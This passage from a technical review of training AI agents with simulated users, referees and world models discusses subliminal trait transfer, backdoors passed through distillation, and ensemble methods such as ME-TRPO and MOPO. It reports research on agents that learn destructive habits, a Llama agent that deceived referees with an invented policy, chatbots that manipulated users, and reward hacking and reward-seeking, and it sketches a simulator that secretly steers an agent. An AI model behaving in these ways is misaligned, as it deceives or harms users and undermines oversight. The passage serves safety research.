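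Dubiński and colleagues also invented a skill that no model could already have, predicting the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs and its student's explained 38%, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula. In repeats with two other random networks, the students did slightly worse than the linear formula.

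Except in the letter-counting experiment, these students trained on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the token the teacher wrote. A student that saw only the text learned the format of the random-network task but nothing about the answers. The French backdoor passed through text alone, but this required 4.5 million number lists, and the student answered in French 8.5% of the time. Letter counting passed through text more easily, perhaps because the student could already do it to some extent.

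The 59.8% for letter counting also came from training only the model's attention layers, which Dubiński and colleagues call unrealistic. Training the more usual choice of layers gave 44.1%. A different model, Nemotron, learned nothing about counting from the Qwen teacher's answers. It scored 9.5% after training on them and 9.3% after training on answers from an ordinary Qwen model.

### Transcripts that a simulator wrote

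Of the simulator set-ups in use, training an agent to imitate generated transcripts is the most similar to these experiments. Even with loss masking, the agent still trains on its own lines in the transcript, which the simulator may also have written. Simia used OpenAI models to write transcripts for agents that were mostly Qwen models, so it didn't meet the condition that the two models share a base model. That condition would hold if a developer used a copy of the agent's starting model to write the transcripts.

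Blank and colleagues' account also suggests a risk particular to simulators. A simulator works from instructions such as "you are an impatient customer", which can act like steering vectors. If one model writes a whole conversation under such an instruction, the impatience might also affect the agent's lines in ways a reader wouldn't notice. This is an inference from experiments with favorite animals, which didn't involve role-play.

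*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) provides the closest test. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 150 tasks where the right answer was to delete something, which left it prone to destructive actions. The fine-tuned model then wrote 400 plans for harmless tasks, such as recording the results of a load test. The researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "clean". They trained fresh copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining plans, then gave those copies 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where the agent could delete something or choose a milder action like archiving it.

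The table compares these students with students of a control teacher, which had trained on the same 150 tasks but with reversible actions instead of deletions. In the multi-turn test, software ran the agent's tool calls and returned the results.

| Llama-3.1-8B agent | Destructive action first, single plan | Destructive action first, multi-turn | Multi-turn episodes that ended in destruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
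| Before training | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the control teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the teacher prone to deletion | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The control shows that fine-tuning on short, decisive plans alone makes an agent somewhat more destructive, but most of the increase depends on the teacher's habit. The students' default changed when the instructions left the choice open, but they rarely destroyed anything when the prompt forbade it. Results varied greatly between training runs, with rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8% across three runs in the single-plan test.

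Stricter filtering didn't help. Dang and colleagues had another language model check 1,200 surviving plans, and it removed only one. The original filter may have helped pass on the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the control's, so the two students trained on different mixtures of tasks. Those differences could have conveyed the habit even if every remaining plan was harmless. Selection can't be the whole explanation, though, because the habit still passed from 14- and 32-billion-parameter teachers, and the filter kept most of their plans.

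These plans were only about ten words long, so they were very different from a full rollout. One part of the study was closer to Simia because the teacher wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of each conversation. This teacher tended to give everyone full access to files, and the researchers replaced every such command with a safer one before training. The student still gave full access first in 2 of the 26 tasks where it changed permissions, while the original model never did so in 85. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from chance with a single run.

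In the same study, a Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose a destructive action first in 25.5% of tasks, up from 16.2%. This might suggest transfer between model families, but the study had no matching control for Qwen, and the short format could account for much of the increase. Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher that was destructive only after a trigger phrase, and its students didn't learn this behavior. This result differs from that of the French backdoor, possibly because this teacher had learned its rule less thoroughly.

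### When the student sees only scores

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own outputs, so it can't pick up a preference from a teacher's text. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* tested whether it can pick one up from a referee's scores instead.

The students were two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, which wrote lists of invented words or decimal numbers. The referee was a copy of the student's starting model that had been either instructed to love a certain animal or fine-tuned to prefer it. Each list's reward was the logarithm of the probability that the referee would have written the same list. Training ran for 80 steps of GRPO, which compared the lists in groups of eight. A list that contained an animal's name got the lowest score in its group, and the number lists couldn't contain any letters.

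Training shifts a student's preferences for many reasons unrelated to the referee's favorite animal. To separate these, the researchers paired each run with a twin that had the same starting weights and prompts but a referee that preferred another animal. They measured the student's preference margin B, which is the log-probability of the first animal's name minus that of the second, averaged over 40 questions. If ΔB₁ and ΔB₂ are the changes in B under the two referees, transfer is

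S = ½(ΔB₁ − ΔB₂).

The twin is necessary because the student's preference can shift the same way whichever animal the referee loves. When Llama wrote number lists for a referee told to love sloths, its margin in favor of sloths over lemurs fell by 0.59 on average across eight runs. With a referee that loved lemurs, the margin fell by 0.77, so S was about +0.09, in the referee's direction. Without the twin, the first result would suggest that the referee had made the student like sloths less.

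The study covered 48 combinations of two students, two ways of giving the referee its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. In two of them, the student wrote too few valid lists to continue. Transfer was statistically clear in 17 of the other 46, at a false-discovery rate of 5%, and always in the direction of the referee's preference. Six of the 17 used number lists. In another, a referee that preferred slugs rewarded lists with words such as "squishy" and "goo", so that result wasn't entirely free of visible signs, but the rest held up without it.

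The effects were small. A typical S was 0.035, so the odds of the first animal's name against the second's were about 1.07 times as high with one referee as with the other (e^{2 × 0.035} ≈ 1.07). When the researchers sampled answers in twelve combinations, the student's choice of animal shifted towards the referee's in two, by less than one percentage point, and neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Runs also differed so much by chance that a single run provides almost no information about the referee's influence. The effect may also fade. In one combination that the researchers trained for twice as long, S peaked at 0.10 around step 48 and fell to 0.02 by step 160.

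### Four stages between a referee's preference and an answer

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* breaks the process into four stages and measures each one. The referee's preference must affect its scores (*emission*), and the lists it favors must move the student towards preferring the same animal (*absorption*). These shifts must then add up over many updates (*transfer*) and affect the student's answers (*behavior*).

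The first two stages follow from the policy gradient. Let d(c) be half the difference between the advantages that the two referees give to list c. Let k(c) measure how much more likely the student becomes to write c if its weights move towards the first animal. For a small first step with step size η, the transfer is approximately

S₁ ≈ η Σ d(c) · k(c),

where the sum runs over all the lists in that step. If the two quantities tend to be positive together, the student moves towards the referee's animal. If lists that the referee favors have a negative k, it moves away.

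The researchers found emission in 45 of the 46 combinations and could partly see how it worked. With invented words, a referee favored strings that shared letters with its animal's name. With numbers, the referee preferred slightly larger or smaller values depending on its animal, in an order unrelated to the animals' real sizes. Someone reading the lists would not recognize either pattern as a preference for an animal.

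Absorption was a better predictor of transfer, with a correlation of about 0.5 across combinations, but it was unreliable. The combination with the strongest positive absorption showed no clear transfer. The relation between d and k can also reverse during training as the student starts to write different lists. A classifier based on absorption correctly predicted whether transfer would be statistically clear in 57% of combinations, while always predicting no would have been correct in 61%. The stages are therefore more useful for explaining why a preference did or didn't pass than for certifying a referee as safe.

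An intervention on the reward provides stronger evidence about the cause. In two combinations, both referees scored every list, and the researchers split the reward into the part the referees shared and the part on which they differed:

r = c + αs, with c = (r_own + r_other)/2 and s = (r_own − r_other)/2.

Here c is the shared part, and α = 1 gives the ordinary reward. Setting α to 0 removed the difference and lowered S from 0.07 to −0.03 in one combination and from 0.09 to 0.00 in the other. The students still changed about as much overall and wrote as many valid lists, so the loss of transfer wasn't due to weaker training. Doubling the difference didn't produce a statistically clear increase in S in either combination.

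### Referees built on other models

The researchers then replaced each referee with the small model from the other family, so that Qwen scored Llama's lists and Llama scored Qwen's. None of the 46 combinations met the standard for clear transfer. The precision-weighted average S was 0.002, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.016 for the original referees.

The new referees' preferences still affected their scores, but they favored different lists than the student's own model did. On the same lists, a preference's effect on another model's scores had a correlation of at most 0.12 with its effect on the scores from the student's own model. For example, what helped one model express a love of sloths was not what moved the other towards them.

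Larger referees from the same family also didn't detectably transfer their preferences. The researchers tried 8-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen referees on eight combinations that had shown transfer before, and none of the 16 tests met the standard. Sharing a developer and a family name therefore wasn't enough to produce detectable transfer in these tests.

These results are relevant to systems that meet the shared-base condition because the referee is a copy of the agent's starting model, such as those of Tang and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues. However, the referees in those two systems judged the quality of the work, which the referee in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* never did.

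That difference probably matters. In two combinations, the researchers replaced the eight scores in a group with their ranks, and the transfer hardly changed, so the preference seems to be transmitted through how the referee orders the attempts. Likelihoods can separate eight attempts that are almost equally good, while a referee that gives only 1, 0 or −1 leaves many of them tied, so a faint preference has fewer ways to affect the order. On the other hand, a hidden preference might affect judgements of quality in ways that it doesn't affect likelihoods. Finding out would require a test with a scoring rubric and a larger agent.

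### Rude, harsh and persuasive referees

The researchers repeated the experiment with traits a developer would not want. They told one referee in each pair that it loved being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the other that it loved being polite, gentle or neutral. The students still wrote only invented words or numbers. Each of the twelve combinations had 40 pairs of runs, which made small effects easier to detect.

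After 80 steps, six combinations showed clear transfer, but in two of these the student moved away from the referee's preference. Qwen students that wrote number lists for a referee that favored rudeness described themselves as less rude than their counterparts, whose referee favored politeness. The other reversal involved persuasiveness, where the student had at first moved towards the referee's preference. The clearest effect in the expected direction was for harshness, in Qwen students that wrote invented words.

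When the effect reached the students' answers, it was again small. In three combinations, all with Qwen, the student's more likely answer moved towards the referee's trait at some point in training, by at most one percentage point. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* calls this a safety risk in standard GRPO. The result shows that an undesirable disposition can influence a student that never reads about it, but not that a student becomes noticeably rude.

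The reversals also make this a poor method for deliberate manipulation. The direction of the effect depends on the student's gradients, which a referee has no access to and which change during training. An attempt by the referee to make an agent ruder might make it more polite.

### A simulator with goals of its own

A simulator that did have goals for the agent could pursue them more dependably through its control over what happens after each action. It could stage situations in which the behavior it prefers works and other behavior fails. This wouldn't require a shared base model, because the agent would be learning from ordinary experience.

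Suppose a simulator prefers the agent to obey anyone who claims authority. Whenever a customer says they are a store manager, the simulator makes the claim true. If the agent asks for proof, the customer sometimes gets annoyed and leaves. Say the agent completes 90% of these conversations when it trusts the claim and 60% when it asks for proof. Under the formula from the refund example, with a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and an agent that initially trusts the claim half the time, the odds of trusting rise to e³, or about 20 to 1. If only 1% of customers claim to be managers, this habit changes the overall success rate by less than half a percentage point.

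Nothing in this example is obviously wrong. Each conversation is plausible, and even a reward computed from a real database would be correct, since every refund was due. The agent has learned a rule that is reasonable if nobody lies about being a manager, and would be dangerous only in a shop where some people do.

Several experiments support parts of this argument. Zeng and colleagues' customer-service agents adapted to one simulated customer even though a database supplied the reward. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded it. GenEnv trained a simulator to choose tasks according to their effect on the agent's success rate, which shows that a simulator can learn to steer a curriculum. But in each case, either the researchers chose the objective or the behavior that the simulator would reward, or the effect was an accident. None of these researchers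 gave a simulator a goal for the agent and left it to work out how to achieve it.

The argument therefore depends on assumptions that the experiments don't establish. The simulator would need a fairly stable preference about how other models behave, and some idea that its outputs will be used to train another model. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 show that a model can act on its beliefs about a training process, but they concern the model's own reward, not its influence on another model. The simulator would also have to guess which situations would train the agent toward the behavior it prefers, without seeing the agent's weights or, usually, its progress.

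The simulator wouldn't need a memory of earlier rollouts to pursue a simple aim. Each rollout is a separate conversation, but copies of one model with the same preference would make similar choices in all of them, and GRPO would add up the results. A plan with stages, such as first building the agent's trust and then exploiting it, would be much harder to carry out without memory.

Unlike subliminal signals, staged situations appear in the transcripts. A reviewer who read conversations one at a time would probably miss the pattern. The reviewer could find it by comparing how often people who claim to be managers really are managers in the simulations and in real records, but it is difficult to know what to count.

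Researchers could test this directly using a shop with a real database and two copies of a simulated customer. One copy would have a hidden instruction to make agents more trusting of authority, without being told how. Researchers would train identical agents, one with each copy, and then test both with customers who falsely claim to be managers. If the simulator came from a different model family than the agents, and the reward depended only on the database, any difference would be unlikely to come from subliminal learning. Repeating the test with a simulator that had acquired the goal through training would come closer to the case that worries safety researchers.

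## Training against several simulators

Developers have two reasons to train an agent with several simulators at once (a simulator ensemble). A phrase that persuades a customer simulated by one model may not persuade one simulated by another, and hidden preferences don't seem to pass between agents and simulators built on different base models. Developers can pick one simulator at random for each rollout, combine the outputs of several, or lower the reward where their outputs disagree.

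### Random draws and combined scores

Picking one simulator at random for each rollout takes about as much compute as training with a single simulator, because each rollout still uses only one. It also reduces the average reward for a trick that works on only one simulator. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent succeeds 60% of the time with each of five simulated customers, and that a certain phrase raises this to 90% with one customer but lowers it to 55% with the other four. The average is then 62%, so the phrase gains the agent 2 percentage points instead of the 30 it would gain in training with the first customer alone. Training would still favor the phrase unless it lowered success by more than 7.5 points with each of the other four.

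An agent that can recognize the susceptible customer avoids even that drawback. It can use the phrase with that customer alone and succeed 66% of the time. Williams and colleagues' chatbots learned to treat 2% of users differently in this way. An agent may be able to recognize the language model behind a customer from its writing style within a message or two. Developers could make this harder by having different models write successive replies from the same customer, though the customer's personality might then change partway through the conversation.

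With GRPO, if some of the eight attempts at a task meet an easygoing customer and others a difficult one, the update partly rewards attempts for getting the easygoing customer. This error is random, so it mostly slows learning. Giving all eight attempts the same customer removes it.

Combining outputs works best for referees, because their scores are numbers, unlike order records. The referee in the earlier example passes 20% of bad attempts and fails 10% of good ones. Averaging the scores of three such referees would still give bad attempts a mean score of 0.2 and good ones 0.9, but the scores would vary less from one attempt to the next. The table shows two stricter rules, assuming the three referees make mistakes independently.

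| Rule | Bad attempts that pass | Good attempts that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One referee decides | 20% | 10% |
| At least two of three must pass the attempt | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three must pass it (the minimum score) | 0.8% | 27.1% |

Taking the minimum protects against a lenient referee but keeps every mistake a strict one makes. If the panel included Yue and Vance's strict referee, an agent would still learn not to name the capitals of former states, even if the other referees judged those answers correctly. If all three referees made the same mistakes, every row of the table would match the top row.

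### ME-TRPO and the value of switching at every step

Research on world models provides the clearest evidence that ensembles reduce exploitation. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained policies to control six simulated bodies, including a swimmer, an ant and a humanoid. Their method, ME-TRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The policy acts in the original environment for 3,000 time steps (6,000 for the humanoid).
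2. Several networks learn to predict the next state from all the data so far. They differ only in their starting weights and the order in which they see the examples.
3. The policy trains inside these networks, with a randomly chosen one predicting each step.
4. Training pauses to collect new data when the latest updates improve the policy in fewer than about 70% of the networks.

With a single network, the policy overfitted. On the swimmer task, its predicted performance rose during each round of policy training while its real performance fell. Policies trained with 5, 10 or 20 networks did progressively better, and the improvement was larger on harder tasks such as the ant, where a world model can make more errors. The full method needed about a hundredth of the data to match algorithms that don't use a world model.

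Kurutach and colleagues also compared ways of using five networks. Choosing a network anew at every step was the most robust method. When the policy trained on the mean or median of the five predictions, its performance on one task fell late in training, a sign of overfitting. Keeping the same network for a whole episode could also let the policy overfit to one or more of the networks. Training against several language-model simulators may carry the same risk, because the simplest way to do it is to draw one simulator per rollout.

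ME-TRPO kept training its networks on new real data, which doesn't happen with a fixed set of simulators. If all the networks shared an error and the policy exploited it, the next round of real data would show what actually happened, and all the networks would learn from it. The experiments therefore don't show how well an ensemble works without this correction.

### Penalties for uncertainty in MOPO and MOReL

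Some methods work only from recorded data, with no chance to try anything in the real environment. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, protect such a policy by changing its reward to

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a).

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the world model is about the result of action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty for that uncertainty.

The reason this works starts with an exact formula for the error in a policy's simulated score. Let V(s) be the reward the policy can still expect in reality from state s. Let G(s, a) be the average of V over the simulated next states minus its average over the real ones. Then

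J_T′(π) − J_T(π) = γ E′[G(s, a)],

where T is the real environment, T′ is the world model and E′ adds up the discounted values over a simulated run. If c · u(s, a) is always at least as large as the size of G(s, a), setting λ = γc makes the penalized score a lower bound on the real one. A policy that scores well under the penalty must then do well in reality. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy under the penalty, π̂, satisfies

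J_T(π̂) ≥ J_T(π) − 2λE′_π[u(s, a)]

for every other policy π. The trained policy can be worse than another only if the other one relies on parts of the model that u marks as uncertain.

In the shop, suppose a refund earns 1, there is no discounting, and u is the error in the simulator's probabilities, from 0 to 1. An agent that invents an order number earns 1 in simulation, but the real database would have returned an error message, so u is also 1 and the penalized reward is 0. An agent that asks for the number keeps its full reward. This calculation depends on u being right, and a developer who knew the simulator's error could correct it.

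In practice, MOPO has to estimate the model's error. Each network in its ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, and u is the largest standard deviation that any of them predicts. u can be small even when the networks disagree, because each could predict a narrow range in a different place. Later methods often measure disagreement, and the textbook-style *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as typical of MOPO-style penalties. Yu and colleagues say that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ as a setting to adjust.

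MOPO was tested on 12 sets of recorded movements, with scores scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. The table compares MOPO with a similar method that has no penalty and with simply imitating the recordings.

| Data | Imitation | World model without penalty | World model with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 12 sets | 25.1 | 23.5 | 36.7 |
| Half Cheetah, partly expert data | 35.8 | 9.7 | 63.3 |
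| Hopper, partly expert data | 111.9 | 56.0 | 23.7 |

The penalty helped on 11 of the 12 datasets, though results varied widely between runs. The exception was Hopper with partly expert data, where MOPO scored far below imitation. If u were accurate, the theorem would rule out such a shortfall unless the model was unreliable even close to its data, so u must sometimes be a poor guess.

A policy trained with the penalty could still improve on its data. In one task, the recordings showed a simulated cheetah running, and the policy had to make it jump. MOPO scored 4,017 points, compared with 2,971 without the penalty and 1,809 for the best recorded run.

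MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues published in the same year, ends the simulated run when uncertainty passes a threshold, instead of applying a gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues argue that a gradual penalty has the advantage of letting a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines a version of MOPO's penalty with a learned world model to train real robots.

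Applying either method to language models requires a sensible measure of disagreement between simulators. Two simulated databases will generate different prices for the same lamp, so a penalty based on differences in their text would apply to every lookup. A developer would have to compare consequences instead, such as whether the order exists and whether the rules allow a refund.

Simulators may also disagree about how a customer will respond because real people react differently to the same message. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes this inherent variation from ignorance due to limited data. A penalty for disagreement should target only the ignorance. Otherwise, the agent will learn to avoid conversations in which people's reactions vary, such as complaints.

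### Reward models that share their errors

In 2023, two groups tested ensembles of reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as correct and trained smaller models on its preferences. They combined the smaller models' scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance between models. When they generated many replies and kept the one with the highest combined score, the minimum and the variance penalty almost eliminated overoptimization and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented it.

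However, their setup favored ensembles. The fair grader's labels were correct by definition, apart from some random noise that the researchers added. The smaller models could make individual mistakes, but they couldn't all learn the same bias from the labels.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models with about equal accuracy on ordinary test data gave very different scores once a policy had trained against one of them. Ensembles of reward models reduced reward hacking, and they helped more when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the final fine-tuning differed. But some reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. For example, they all overrated answers written as lists, so policies learned to write lists.

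### Why different language models make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from overlapping text, mostly from the web, and their developers use similar methods to turn them into assistants. Many models also train on the outputs of other models, so two simulators with different names may both derive from the same earlier model.

In one experiment described earlier, four simulators from different companies recorded the same plausible but wrong status after a call returned borrowed equipment. A vote among them would have chosen the wrong answer, and a penalty for disagreement would have had no effect. The Llama agent that invented a platform policy deceived a Qwen referee, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Those three models are related, because the Qwen referee had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's scores and OpenAI made the other two. However, the problem isn't limited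 to closely related models. After Zhou's Qwen model trained on its own verdicts, Llama and Gemma also accepted more of its wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question, they would have matched a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture made more similar errors, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. Replacing weak simulators with strong ones could therefore make the ensemble less diverse, even if each simulator is better.

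A short calculation shows how much correlation limits an ensemble. Suppose each of K simulators makes an error with variance σ² in scoring an attempt, and any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum is K variances plus K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by K² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K].

The table shows how much of a single simulator's variance the average removes.

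| Correlation | 2 simulators | 5 simulators | 20 simulators | Unlimited number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 32% | 38% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.6, five simulators remove 32% of the variance, and adding more can never remove over 40%. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of the error, falls by only 18% with five simulators and by at most 23% with more. Kim and colleagues' 60% counts matching answers only on questions that both models got wrong, so it can't be used as the correlation in the formula. Developers would have to measure the correlation for their own task.

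In the earlier example of ten ways to handle a complaint, an agent that chose the approach with the highest simulated score picked one that the simulator overrated by about 23 percentage points. Averaging the scores from five simulators whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would reduce that to about 19 points, or to about 10 if their errors were independent.

The formula also leaves out any bias common to all the simulators. Suppose they all overrate false promises by 20 points on average, with individual errors of about 10 points around that. The root-mean-square error is 22.4 points for one simulator, 21.6 for the average of five whose individual errors have a correlation of 0.6, and 21.4 for the average of an unlimited number, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared 20 points. If every simulated database accepts invented order numbers, the agent earns full reward whether the reward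 comes from a randomly chosen simulator, the mean or the minimum, and a penalty for disagreement is zero because the simulators agree.

### Personas, temperature and different base models

Running several unrelated models is less convenient than giving one model several prompts. A developer can write a hundred personas in an afternoon, but they all run on the same network. Raising the temperature has a similar limitation. A model that prefers a polite word to a blunt one by 99 to 1 at a temperature of 1 still prefers it by about 10 to 1 at a temperature of 2. Even so, a higher temperature can help, as LOGIGEN's agent became more robust when its simulated customer had one.

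Suh and colleagues tested personas more directly. They gave each simulated user a random description, such as an instruction to be impatient. On WildBench, the assistant trained with these personas beat the one whose simulated user had a simple prompt 56.6% of the time. But it lost 58.5% of the time to the assistant whose simulated user was trained on human messages. The table shows the assistants' scores, out of 100, with simulated users that may differ from those used in their training.

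| Simulated user in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained with simple prompt | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned user |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple prompt | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned on people's messages | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on messages from a later period | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

With the simple-prompt user, the three trained assistants score almost the same. With the user in the last row, which none of them had trained with, the assistant trained with personas closes a little over a third of the gap between the simple-prompt assistant and the one trained with human data. Training with personas therefore worked better than training with no variety, but training with a single simulator that had learned something new about people worked better still.

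These results fit Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that separate pretraining produces more useful variety than separate fine-tuning. ME-TRPO's networks varied usefully even though they differed only in starting weights and the order of their data, because they made mistakes mainly where data was scarce, and their predictions differed there. A language model playing a customer has learned from plenty of data about polite, cooperative assistants, and other models have learned from much the same data. Changing the persona or random seed doesn't remove their shared habit of being polite and cooperative.

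This is still indirect evidence about ensembles, because Suh and colleagues trained each assistant with one kind of simulated user and never mixed several base models. They averaged the scores of two referees, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, but used the same pair in every run, so the experiment doesn't isolate the second referee's effect. A fair test would train some agents with one base model playing five personas and otherwise identical agents with five base models, keep the number of rollouts equal, and compare how the agents perform with people.

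### What variety favors

More simulators also change which strategies spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict this. Suppose a share p of rollouts shows some behavior, and its reward is g within-group standard deviations above the alternatives. Under GRPO, its log-odds L = log(p/(1 − p)) then change at a rate of about

dL/dt ≈ 2κηg · p(1 − p),

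where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Predictions from this formula, with the constant fitted to one run, were more accurate than predictions based only on how common a behavior was before reinforcement learning.

Training can make a behavior more common even if the behavior doesn't contribute to the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy whose reward depended on the quality of its actions. A separate trait that had no effect on the reward became more common when it tended to accompany good actions and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones.

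Suppose a developer divides a fixed number of rollouts evenly among ten simulators. A trick that works on one simulator and makes no difference on the others earns an advantage in only a tenth of the rollouts, while a strategy that works on all ten earns it in every rollout. If practice with one simulator carries over to the others, the agent learns the general strategy as fast as it would with a single simulator, but gets only a tenth as much training on the trick.

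*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. These include asking for the order number and checking it, which is useful in any shop, but also reward-seeking.

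An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, shows how varied training could favor reward-seeking. In the model, an agent can succeed through skills specific to each environment or by reasoning about reward. If the reasoning carries over between environments and the specific skills don't, reward-seeking prevails once training is varied enough. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more variety this takes. The conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions about what carries over, and much of what a customer-service agent learns about tools and store rules probably carries over too.

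Reward-seeking could make an ensemble's success misleading. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a model that could cheat on a coding test but decides not to, only because a grader would probably catch it. A larger panel of referees would catch more cheating, but by the same logic it could also reward an agent for predicting what the panel will catch.

Evidence on how readily this happens is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, looked for the same effect in the open model Olmo 3 and didn't find it. Both studies compared stages of training rather than training runs that differed in variety, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

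The effect of using several simulators depends largely on which parts of training vary. If a developer uses ten simulated customers and one language-model referee, tricks that work on only one customer earn less reward, but anything the referee scores highly earns reward in every rollout. The ensemble would then shift the agent's learning from exploiting the customers' weaknesses to exploiting the referee's. Varying the referees as well would reduce the effect of their individual quirks, but not of the biases they share. If the reward comes from a database check instead, the agent has to make the correct changes to the database to earn it, whichever customer it meets.

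## Tying the simulator to reality and testing the agent outside it

Adding more simulators doesn't remove an error that they all make. Correcting it requires information from outside the simulators, such as records of real interactions, real software, or people's behavior and judgement. Developers can use this information to improve the simulators and to check what an agent has learned from them.

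### Short rollouts from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which limits how long an agent spends in a world model at a time. The agent acts in the real environment and stores every state it reaches. Training then picks stored states at random and continues from each one inside the world model for k steps, with the current policy choosing the actions. A long task therefore produces many short simulated rollouts that start from every stage of the task, instead of a few long ones that start at the beginning.

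Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's real reward. It takes the reward from these partly simulated rollouts and subtracts a penalty, which simplifies to

2r_max · [γ^k · ε_π/(1 − γ)² + k · ε_m/(1 − γ)].

Here r_max is the largest reward for one step. ε_π measures how far the current policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and ε_m is the world model's error under the current policy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. As k grows, the first term shrinks because a longer simulated stretch depends less on the old policy, and the second term grows because the model's errors add up. An extra step after the first k improves the guarantee only if γ^k · ε_π exceeds ε_m. With γ = 0.9 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 7 steps for a model error of 0.05, 3 steps for an error of 0.08, and 0 steps for an error of 0.1 or more.

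An earlier version of the bound never justified using the model, because it assumed that the model's error could grow by twice the change in the policy. Under that assumption, the penalty for even one simulated step exceeds the gain. Janner and colleagues then measured the growth and found that it was slower when the model had learned from more data. The bound is still loose. In the 7-step example, the penalty is about 17 times r_max, although a policy's total reward can't exceed 10 times r_max. The formula explains the trade-off but doesn't guarantee how well any particular policy will perform.

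MBPO learned from less real data than earlier model-based methods and eventually matched the best model-free methods. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers often use 5 to 20 simulated transitions for each real one once they trust the model. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the stored data both determines where the model is accurate and supplies the states from which rollouts start. Short rollouts therefore stay mostly among states the model has learned about.

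### What a real state is for a language agent

The closest equivalent for a shop agent is a recorded conversation with a real customer, cut off after, say, the sixth message, with a copy of the database from that moment. A language model can continue the transcript as many times as GRPO needs. But the record leaves out part of the state, namely what the customer wanted and how annoyed they were. The simulator has to guess both, and may have a customer who was about to argue accept the first offer instead.

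Another difficulty is that if the reward comes only at the end of the task, a rollout that stops after two more turns doesn't have one yet. MBPO uses a learning algorithm that estimates future reward from every state, but GRPO doesn't. LOGIGEN's measure of progress in the database could supply a score partway through, but there is no equally simple measure of whether a half-finished conversation is going well.

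A developer might go further and train the agent only on single replies to recorded conversations. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* shows why this falls short. If the new policy differs from the recorded one by ε_i at turn i of H turns, the difference in their real rewards can be as large as

R_max · Σ (H − i) · ε_i,

where R_max is the largest reward per turn. Early differences get the most weight because they affect every later turn. An agent trained this way also gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, since the recorded conversations contain someone else's. The starting points need regular updates with real conversations that the current agent has had, and those are the most expensive kind.

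Short rollouts limit drift, consistent with the idea of a safe horizon, but they don't protect against errors that are rewarded immediately. An agent needs only one simulated tool call to learn that an invented order number works. Short rollouts also don't correct bias in the model that judges the agent.

### Correcting predictions with recorded outcomes

Fröhlich, Zeilinger and colleagues (2021), in *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning*, use real data at every simulated step, not just at the start. Their method takes a recorded transition and asks the world model only how the result would change if the state or action were different:

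next state = recorded next state + f(s, a) − f(ŝ, â).

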